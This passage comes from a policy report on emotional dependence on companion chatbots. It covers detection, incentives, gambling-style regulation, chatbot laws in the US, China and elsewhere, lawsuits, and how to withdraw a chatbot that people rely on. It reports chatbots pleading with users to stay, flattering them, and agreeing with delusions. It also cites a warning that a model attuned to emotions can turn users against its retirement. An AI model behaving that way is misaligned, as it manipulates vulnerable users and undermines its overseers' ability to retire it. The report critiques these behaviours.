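If only 12% of alarms are right, the company should respond in ways that do little harm to users flagged by mistake. With flagged users, the chatbot could stop using flattery, stop claiming to have feelings, or ask whether they have talked to a friend about what is troubling them. Locking accounts or alerting families would be much harder to justify, because either step would wrongly affect about seven people for each person correctly identified. A sudden lock could also distress the person it was meant to protect.

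The acceptable error rate depends on the danger. It is worth showing a crisis line number to someone who seems to be planning suicide even if most alarms are false, because an unnecessary phone number does little harm and a missed case could be fatal.

Some of the gentlest measures do not require the company to detect which users are dependent. If less flattery helps dependent users and does no harm to anyone else, the company can make it the default. This is the population approach from gambling, and it also reaches the 150 affected users whom the software missed. Detection is more useful for measures that would help some people but inconvenience many others, such as a 15-minute lock late at night.

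All users lose some privacy, because the software has to scan a million people's conversations to find 1,500 who are dependent. Human review would reduce privacy further, because reviewers would read the private conversations of about seven people who were not dependent for each dependent user they found. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that software is rating their attachment.

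The ratings could also be misused. A list of the most attached users can help a clinician, but a marketing department can also use it to find users who would pay more to keep their companion. A company could reduce these risks by checking account records before reading conversations, deleting ratings quickly, barring their use in marketing and telling users what it looks for.

### Would companies lose money?

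Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three give companies a reason to keep people engaged. The incentive is strongest with advertising, since longer sessions leave room for more adverts. When a subscriber pays a flat fee, each message adds to the company's costs, so the company gains from keeping the subscriber but not from longer sessions.

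An overly warm or clingy chatbot can put users off, as the warmest version did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. De Freitas and colleagues found that people were much more inclined to quit an app when its chatbot pleaded with them to stay or pretended to hold them back, although the participants were judging a fictional app after reading one exchange. A lonely person who has used a companion chatbot for a year may be more forgiving.

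Companies therefore have a commercial reason to remove the crudest tactics, but not necessarily the most effective ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest at moderate warmth. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, and the hint did not make them more inclined to stop using it altogether. If companies compete mainly to keep customers, they may settle on a chatbot that is pleasant, moderately warm and hard to leave.

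Flourish, the app with no manipulative farewells, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. At the time of the audit, it was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. One app is too little evidence to conclude that the business model explains the lack of manipulative farewells, but the result fits the view that incentives matter.

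Companies could also change how they judge new features. Many product teams consider a feature successful if people use the app more, which favors features that prolong conversations. If a company instead asked a random sample of users the next morning whether they wished they had stopped sooner, the same features might count as failures.

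## What does the law require of chatbot companies?

Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots pleasant and hard to leave, so the law will probably need to require some safeguards. Legislators have moved quickly since 2025, mostly to address suicide and sexual content and to make companies tell users that they are talking to software. Rules against emotional dependence are rarer, and in the United States they mainly protect children. Britain's gambling rules are a useful comparison because they show how much a country can demand of an industry whose product seriously harms a minority of its customers.

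### What British gambling companies must do

An online gambling company needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to take bets from people in Great Britain. Before a customer can bet, the company must verify their age and identity and check whether they are on the national self-exclusion register. Once a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by £150 within 30 days, the company must also check public information for signs of financial trouble, such as a bankruptcy order.

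The company must then watch for signs of harm in how much customers spend, how long they play and how their behaviour changes. If the signs are strong, it must act promptly and stop sending the customer bonus offers. It must also evaluate whether its interventions work. The Commission can fine companies or take away their licences if they fail to meet these requirements. In 2023 the William Hill group paid £19.2 million for failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks.

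Other rules protect customers whom these checks miss. Customers can stake at most £5 a spin on online slot machines, or £2 if they are under 25. Since April 2025, online gambling companies have paid a levy of 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. Half of the money goes to treatment, and the rest to prevention and research.

### Twelve American state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

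All 12 laws require companies to tell users they are talking to AI. They also require a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Some extend this to eating disorders or threats to other people. Oregon's law goes furthest on follow-up, requiring companies to draw on clinical expertise to decide what else the chatbot should do if someone remains suicidal after a referral.

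Many of the laws also require repeated reminders, although nobody has tested whether these help. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), five states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and four require reminders only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Ten of the laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. Companies generally have to take reasonable steps to block sexual content, avoid rewarding children for longer use, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Most of these duties apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Under Connecticut's stricter test, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it could foresee that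 the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

Adults get much less legal protection than minors. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that no American statute specifically bars companies from inducing dependence in adults. The laws in Oregon and Washington, for example, restrict messages in which a chatbot acts as though the user is abandoning it, but only for minors. From January 2027, companion apps in Washington will have to stop pleading with users under 18 who say goodbye.

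The laws also differ on which chatbots they cover, which matters because far more people turn to general-purpose assistants for company than to companion apps. Five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. New York's 2025 law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) finds it unclear whether that law applies to ChatGPT.

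#### California

California's first law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Companies must publish their procedure for responding to suicidal users and report each year on how often they refer people to crisis services. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably includes some general-purpose assistants.

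Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It replaces the first law's short list of protections for minors with a much longer one (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the new duties begin in July 2027. A company that lets children use its chatbots will have to assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed one, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. It will also have to switch off push notifications and memory between conversations by default, two features that may foster dependence.

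Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Adults will therefore get those protections only if a company decides that checking ages isn't worth the effort.

#### New York

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the American law that deals most directly with dependence. It covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S9051B, lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to under-18s from 1 January 2027. Some concern suicide, drugs or sexual content, but at least half concern the relationship itself. They include chatbot replies that:

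- suggest that the chatbot is human or feels emotions;
- imply a personal relationship with the user;
- flatter the user;
- ask about the user's emotions unprompted;
- use health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
- encourage secrecy or isolation.

The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

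New York's law also affects adults who have not proved their age, because a company can offer the banned features only to people it has verified as adults. If a widower in Buffalo declines the age check, his chatbot may not use anything personal he told it the day before, including that his wife has died. If he passes, the chatbot can use that information, but the law does not stop it from flattering him or pleading with him to stay.

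### Congress, Europe and Australia

By late summer 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, including the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

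The European Union's AI Act treats companion chatbots as low-risk. Its main requirement is that companies disclose that the chatbot is not human, starting on 2 August 2026 according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. This ban might cover extreme cases of engineered dependence, but probably not ordinary ones. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

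Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, depending partly on whether they search the web or let users share content. In February 2026 the government promised to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, and to consult on restricting children's use of them. Duties on illegal content would have little effect on dependence, because chatbots can legally encourage it, for example by telling lonely users that they missed them.

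Australia also regulates content. Industry groups drafted its code, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approved it. The commissioner can seek penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Companies must assess the risk that a chatbot will produce material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages. If it is moderate, they can choose between age checks and safeguards on the content.

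The code is stronger on supervision than the American laws. Companies must employ safety staff, handle complaints and report to the regulator every year. The code also places duties on websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, which could help with chatbots that people run on their own computers. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced approach they studied, although one of the researchers holds an honorary advisory role with the Commissioner. They also find that the code has few explicit rules about unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

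### China's rule against dependence

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Under Article 8, companies may not cater to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction, or damages users' real relationships. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into decisions against their own interests. Both bans protect users of any age.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes more specific duties in China. When a user asks to leave, the company must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation. This would rule out the pleas to stay that are common on American companion apps. When a user shows signs of over-dependence, the company must display a warning that the content comes from AI. The warning does little harm if the user isn't over-dependent.

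Lawyers disagree about who must receive the break reminder after two hours of continuous use. Just Security says all users must get it, while Latham & Watkins says the requirement applies to users who show signs of over-dependence. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives and must provide a restricted mode for them with time limits and parental controls.

A company must file a safety assessment with the authorities before it launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must confirm the filing before they list the app. The assessment includes training data, crisis response, complaints and how long people use the service. Just Security notes that it does not score emotional dependence as a separate category, so a company could pass without measuring the harm that Article 8 prohibits.

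The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even for harm to someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service is a more serious threat. China's two largest AI apps closed their custom companion features on the day the measures took effect.

The measures also exempt work assistants, study tools and other services without continuing emotional interaction. Just Security notes that this leaves it unclear whether a writing assistant that gradually becomes a confidant is exempt.

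The next table shows whom each set of rules protects, and from what.

| Rules | Dependence | Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content | Mistaking AI for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 state laws | Minors, in most of the states | Everyone | Minors, in most of the states | Everyone |
| New York's S9051B | Anyone not confirmed as an adult | Anyone not confirmed as an adult | Anyone not confirmed as an adult | Anyone not confirmed as an adult |
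| Australia's code | Few explicit duties | Depends on the assessed risk | Depends on the assessed risk | Possible in later guidance |
| China's measures | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

### How chatbot laws compare with gambling law

Judged by the British gambling rules, even the strictest chatbot laws have large gaps.

| Duty of a British online gambling company | Nearest duty of a chatbot company |
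|---|---|
| Obtain a licence | File a safety assessment before launch (China) |
| Check every customer's age | Check ages or give everyone the children's version (California and New York, from 2027) |
| Look for customers in trouble and act | Respond to suicidal users (all 12 states); warn over-dependent ones (China) |
| Enforce a maximum stake | Limit minors' time (China); no limit for adults |
| Check a national self-exclusion register | None |
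| Pay for research and treatment | None |

Some gaps in the law are easier to justify than others. A legal limit on adults' hours would be arbitrary for now, and a self-exclusion register would require users to give up their anonymity.

A levy would avoid both problems. At the gambling rate, a company with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay $11 million, which could fund the long trials with heavy users that nobody has run. The government would not have to define dependence, check anyone's age or tell companies what a chatbot may say. But it would need to persuade voters that chatbots do enough harm to justify the charge, and the evidence of harm is much weaker for chatbots than for gambling.

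### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want lawmakers to impose a general duty of care on chatbot companies, as well as banning specific features. The duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They expect any list of banned features to miss much of the harm, because dependence can build up over months of individually harmless messages. They base the duty on a principle found in many areas of law, that those who profit from other people's reliance owe them something in return.

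Specific rules would still apply, but following them would not be enough to satisfy a duty of care. Suppose a company finds that users stay longest when its chatbot answers a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. That reply contains no guilt, flattery or claimed feelings, so a law that bans only those tactics would allow it. Under a duty of care, a company that knew the hint was keeping people up at night would have to stop using it or show that continuing to use it was reasonable.

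Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they could not know in advance what the duty required. They describe how similar pressure changed Britain's Online Safety Act. The government first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but Parliament passed fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. The researchers suggest that courts could limit a chatbot duty by using established legal ideas such as reasonableness, and that regulators and companies could write guidance together, but they leave the details to later work.

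Proving harm would also be difficult if users had to sue for themselves. A British gambler, Graham Calvert, took William Hill to court for accepting his bets after it had agreed to bar him. In 2008 the High Court found that bookmakers owed problem gamblers no general duty of care. William Hill had taken on a narrower duty by agreeing to bar him, but Calvert still lost, because he would probably have ruined himself with another bookmaker. A widower who sued the company behind a companion chatbot would face the similar argument that he was already lonely and would have found another chatbot. A regulator could enforce the duty without proving what caused a particular user's loneliness.

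The requirement to act in users' best interests is harder to defend than the requirement to prevent foreseeable harm, because companies would have to judge what is good for a person's private life, and some users would reject that judgement. A company might be right that the widower should talk to his companion less and see his sister more, but he never asked for its opinion.

### Objections to the new laws

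Vague wording is already a problem with narrower rules. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck points to several broad or undefined categories in New York's law and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law bars flattery and replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. If a 15-year-old asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot has to give something like an opinion and might reasonably add that the better one is very good. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such cases, but companies have only two months between the law's signing and its start date.

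A cautious company may respond by barring children altogether. The Business Council argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill would in effect ban minors from essential tools, including educational ones. The final law bans features rather than access, so a company can still offer a teenager a chatbot without those features for homework. But the law exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so no general-purpose assistant could qualify.

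In the United States, companies can also argue that rules on a chatbot's replies violate the First Amendment. A requirement to disclose a plain fact, such as that the user is talking to AI, is easier to defend than a ban on expressing opinions. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a ruling on appeal. Laws that regulate design, such as California's rules on default settings for memory and notifications, may withstand this challenge better than laws that regulate what a chatbot says.

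New York does not let companies accept a user's word that he is an adult. They must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. In most cases they must delete the data immediately after the check. These rules reduce the risk to privacy, but age checks will still put off some people who confide in a chatbot because nobody knows who they are.

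Age checks also fail. Just Security reports that in China, which has a national identity system, minors can register with an adult's phone number or identity number. Such failures are more serious under American law because nearly all of its protections against dependence end at 18, so a 16-year-old who passes as an adult loses them. Rules that protected every user from the worst tactics would depend much less on accurate age checks.

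Fraser and colleagues take seriously the objection that restrictions can cut people off from support, but they think it carries less weight for chatbots than for social media, because children could use versions with safeguards and fewer of them rely on chatbots so far. They still want restrictions introduced gradually and with notice. China is an example of the risk of abrupt restrictions. Just Security notes that smaller companion apps there kept running after the largest platforms closed their features, so some users may have moved to services with weaker protections.

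### Suing under existing consumer law

State attorneys general can sue chatbot companies under existing consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI under these laws. Five of the eight states are not among the 12 with companion chatbot laws. Arizona's governor had vetoed a companion chatbot bill months earlier.

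The suits cover more than suicide and sexual content. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

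State lawsuits against chatbot companies build on earlier cases. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists behavioural addiction and cognitive decline among the risks that the company allegedly failed to disclose. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that Florida wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. If the court agrees, its ruling could establish a version of the duty that Fraser and colleagues propose, without new legislation.

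OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers and provides break reminders. It also says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average reveals little about heavy use. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the others spent 12 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

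Lawsuits can change an industry. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI similarly argues in its defence that policy should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

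What the states can win depends on which claim succeeds. For deception, they generally have to show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. They would not need to prove that ChatGPT makes people dependent, but OpenAI could then comply by giving clearer warnings without changing the design. To challenge the design as unfair, states usually have to show that it causes substantial harm that users cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the design's benefits. For emotional dependence, they would have to rely on month-long trials of mostly light use, which found small effects.

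## What happens when a chatbot people depend on is withdrawn?

A new law or a lawsuit can lead a company to close a chatbot or change its manner overnight. Harm reduction services are wary of sudden withdrawal because it takes away what a person relies on and leaves the need in place. For example, a patient who loses an opioid prescription may buy street drugs and stop seeing the doctor. Research on such patients supports some caution, but the results are more mixed than this concern implies.

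### What happened when doctors cut opioid doses

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to taper opioid painkillers (reduce the dose in steps) if the harms outweighed the benefits. Some states and health systems then set dose limits with few exceptions.

The best-known study of opioid tapering, *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021), covered 113,618 patients who had taken a stable dose, equal to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, for a year. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) reports that patients had overdose events at a 68% higher rate after a dose reduction than patients did before or without one. They had mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, at about twice the rate. The 68% figure covers hospital visits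 for drug withdrawal, an expected effect of a lower dose, as well as overdoses.

Faster reductions carried more risk, but slower ones were not clearly safe. Every group whose opioid dose fell by 10% a month or more did worse than the group with the slowest reductions. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) found that overdoses and mental health crises were both still more than 50% above their earlier rates one to two years after tapering began.

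Doctors may cut a patient's dose because the patient is already struggling, which would make tapering look more dangerous than it is. Other studies have found smaller risks or none. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, which covered almost 200,000 people, found a small increase in overdose or suicide with tapering and no significant difference with abrupt stopping. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose among people without an opioid use disorder, most of whom probably took lower doses than the patients Agnoli and colleagues studied.

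How long someone has taken the drug may matter more. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed patients who had recently reached long-term, high-dose use, and those who began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses. A later CDC guideline (2022) cites research in which stopping was riskier for people who had taken opioids for longer, and a study in which stopping raised the risk of suicide but lowered the risk of overdose. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, a review by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, found 15 studies. All were observational, so none randomly assigned patients to a dose cut.

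The opioid research gives a reason to be careful with people who have depended on something for years, but it does not prove that a slow ending is always safer than a sudden one. Its figures don't apply to chatbots, which do not produce physical tolerance. The practical lesson is to support people through the change. Joshua Fenton told UC Davis Health he feared that most patients whose doses were being reduced had no close follow-up to check that they were coping.

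### Five withdrawals since 2023

Companies have withdrawn chatbots or popular features from large numbers of users at least five times.

| What the company withdrew | Notice to users | What it offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | Nothing at first; after seven weeks, existing users could restore it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5; GPT-4o returned within days for paying users |
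| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | About four weeks, with a daily time limit | Other features, such as making stories and videos |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks | Newer models |
| Custom personas on Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | About ten days | Doubao directed users to a companion app |

Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide after Italy's data protection authority, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with their Replika, which now answered their advances with "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Posts that mentioned mental health troubles rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of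 posts before the change to 0.65% after. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users looked for ways round the filter. Nobody has counted how many left for other apps.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and had the old model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o over the next nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Many users thought of their companions as inseparable from the model (one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui"), and few described moving to another service. By contrast, when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users rebuilt their companions elsewhere.

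The final retirement was announced in advance but drew a larger protest. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. By then the campaigners had had six months to organise, and they knew that protest had worked once. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, but users who had settled happily on another model had little reason to post under that hashtag, so the figure does not show that few people switched.

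Character.AI came closest to tapering by setting a daily limit before it banned open-ended chat for teenagers. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". They found very little discussion of safety measures for minors in the Reddit communities they studied, so it is unclear how most of the teenagers coped or how many moved to apps with weaker protections.

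The Chinese government published its rules on human-like AI in April, about three months before they took effect, so Doubao and Qwen could have given users much more than ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing a companion they came to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation, and some parents of young children were relieved.

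ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around chatting with characters. This gave attached users an alternative, but it also steered them from a general-purpose assistant to a product designed for companionship. Chinese media said Maoxiang had its own safeguards against addiction, but its privacy policy said only that it "may" check ages. No figures show how many users switched.

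### When the company fails

A chatbot can also disappear because its maker runs out of money. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, though a court still had to approve the sale. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

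Character.AI's users could have lost their companions if nobody had bought the company. The sale instead gives their private conversations to a business they did not choose. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports official objections to this transfer. Deleting the chats would protect privacy but erase the shared history that some users value most. A fair process would ask each adult whether to transfer, download or delete their data.

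Helping users through a closure costs money, and a bankrupt company owes what it has left to its creditors. If a law required companies to plan for closure, they would need to set aside the money while they were still solvent.

### Grief, withdrawal symptoms or anger?

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, give a name to the distress people feel when a mental health chatbot closes or changes for the worse. They distinguish grief over losing a chatbot someone is attached to from addiction-like use, in which a person may become distressed when cutting down. They add that distress at losing a service can also be a consumer protection issue.

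One way to tell these reactions apart is to ask what would relieve them. If a companion app closes, a grieving widower misses that particular companion, so a different chatbot is little comfort. Someone restless and irritable from an interrupted habit might feel better after an hour with any chatbot. A customer who paid for a year and got two months may only want a refund. The same person can have all three reactions.

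Some evidence suggests that the grief is more than a customer's disappointment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing a favourite app, but to mourn the Replika more. They rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for the Replika and 75 for a pet. These were volunteers from Replika's official online communities, so they were probably fonder of it than most users.

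Anger over the loss of choice also seems to be partly separate from grief. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such wording. The posts with coercive terms were no more likely to express grief or betrayal. But only 31 posts used such terms. Wu found a similar mixture of motives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 29% cited users' rights. A language model sorted those posts, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy.

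Withdrawal symptoms are the hardest of the three to identify. Vasiliu considers the reactions to Replika's change similar to withdrawal, though not something a doctor could diagnose. Bereaved people also sleep badly, think constantly about what they have lost and long to have it back, so a Reddit post about these symptoms could describe either withdrawal or grief.

Public posts cannot show how many users were distressed or how long their distress lasted. People also write for an audience, and may exaggerate their grief to put pressure on a company. When a closure is announced in advance, researchers could get better evidence by surveying a random sample of users during the notice period and again for several months afterwards, asking about sleep, mood and what, if anything, had replaced the chatbot.

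### What a planned ending would include

Kelly and colleagues want developers to plan for a chatbot's withdrawal before launching it, as therapists plan from the start for the end of therapy. They recommend telling users at the outset that the service may end, then giving them a minimum notice period with repeated reminders. They cite a study in which therapy clients felt better prepared when they and their counsellor had agreed on the ending than when the counsellor had imposed it. Users can't veto a chatbot's withdrawal, but they could choose their own last day within the notice period.

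Reminders may be upsetting in themselves. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, sadness at parting rose most in the final week. The notice period is therefore more useful if people use it to prepare. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gradually reply less often and hand tasks back to the user. For example, a person who asks it to calm them down every night could practise calming down alone on some nights while it is still available.

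A chatbot can also change without disappearing. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT and spent about two hours a day with them, which cut into his sleep and work. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and ruled out romantic themes. He improved over the next ten days. This is a single case, but it makes a useful comparison with Replika because the man agreed to remove romance, while Replika's users discovered its removal in the middle of a conversation.

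Letting users go back to the old version may soften a change, but only partly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. If the update made their companion cold, they rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the original. With no change and no option to restore, the rating was 8.

Hoping to get a companion back can also keep people from moving on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts and found that users who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it. One repeatedly fed old conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". A button that restores the old version ends these attempts, but uncertainty about whether it will return prolongs them. A company that brings back an old model temporarily should announce at the same time when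 it will be withdrawn for good.

The same case complicates the advice to let people export their conversations. Kelly and colleagues recommend this, as do Poonsiriwong and colleagues, and people have a strong claim to keep a record of their own lives. But people can also use the archive in another failed attempt to revive the companion. Kelly and colleagues also suggest a coping plan and a short summary of the skills a person has practised. These would be less useful for rebuilding the companion.

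Finally, users need to know where to find human help. Kelly and colleagues recommend local lists of crisis lines, clinics and peer groups, with earlier referral and a longer wind-down for people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts. They want these steps to work automatically, because many people use a chatbot when no clinician is available. For the widower, a prompt to tell his sister the closing date might help more than a list of phone numbers. Nobody has tested whether any of these plans reduces distress when a chatbot closes.

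### Should a harmful chatbot stay open for its users' sake?

Kelly and colleagues think that keeping a service running may be better than even the best-planned shutdown. They are discussing mental health tools that have passed thorough checks, and the argument is much weaker for a chatbot that harms people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. If protest were enough to keep a chatbot running, the products that fostered the strongest attachment would be the hardest to withdraw.

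How long a wind-down should last depends on how much harm the chatbot does in the meantime. Suppose that closing it at once would seriously harm 30 users, and that three months of preparation would cut this to 15. If the chatbot seriously harms two people a month, it harms 6 during the delay, but the preparation spares 15, so the delay is worthwhile. If it harms ten a month, it harms 30 during the delay and the preparation still spares only 15, so the company should close it immediately. Nobody has real figures for either kind of harm, and the company should not be the only one to estimate them, because it earns money during the delay.

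A company can often reduce the harm before the closing date. It could stop accepting new users immediately, so that nobody else becomes attached, and switch off the most dangerous behaviour while existing users prepare to leave. Switching off that behaviour is harder when it is also what attracts users, as with a chatbot that comforts people by agreeing with everything they believe. If such a chatbot has to close at once, its users will need help from people, for example through a staffed helpline that opens the same day.

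## Where does the comparison with drugs and gambling fail?

Self-exclusion and gradual withdrawal come from gambling and drug policy, and they suit chatbots only to the extent that the problems are similar. Heavy chatbot use may not be an addiction, and chatbots have practical uses that heroin and slot machines lack. Some of the differences make harm reduction easier. The most serious problem with the comparison is that a drug service can often remove the harm without taking away the drug, but some of the harm from a chatbot may come from the conversation itself.

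### Is heavy chatbot use an addiction?

Psychiatrists accept that people can be addicted to things other than drugs. As Vasiliu explains, both of the main diagnostic manuals include gambling disorder. The World Health Organization's manual also includes gaming disorder, while the American Psychiatric Association's lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Neither manual includes a disorder of chatbot use.

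Researchers who think chatbot addiction may exist often start from six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out. Shen and colleagues used them in their study of Reddit accounts. The last column of the table below applies them to an imaginary student.

| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts | She plans her next conversation during lectures |
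| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | She opens the chatbot whenever she is anxious |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | An hour used to calm her, and now it takes three |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad after cutting back | She is irritable on evenings without it |
| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of life | She misses lectures |
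| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | She deletes the app and reinstalls it within a week |

The diagnostic manuals also specify a time period. For gaming disorder, a person must lose control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continue despite bad consequences, typically for a year. The American proposal requires at least five of nine symptoms within 12 months. A student who missed three lectures in one month would probably not qualify for an equivalent chatbot diagnosis.

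#### The case for the label

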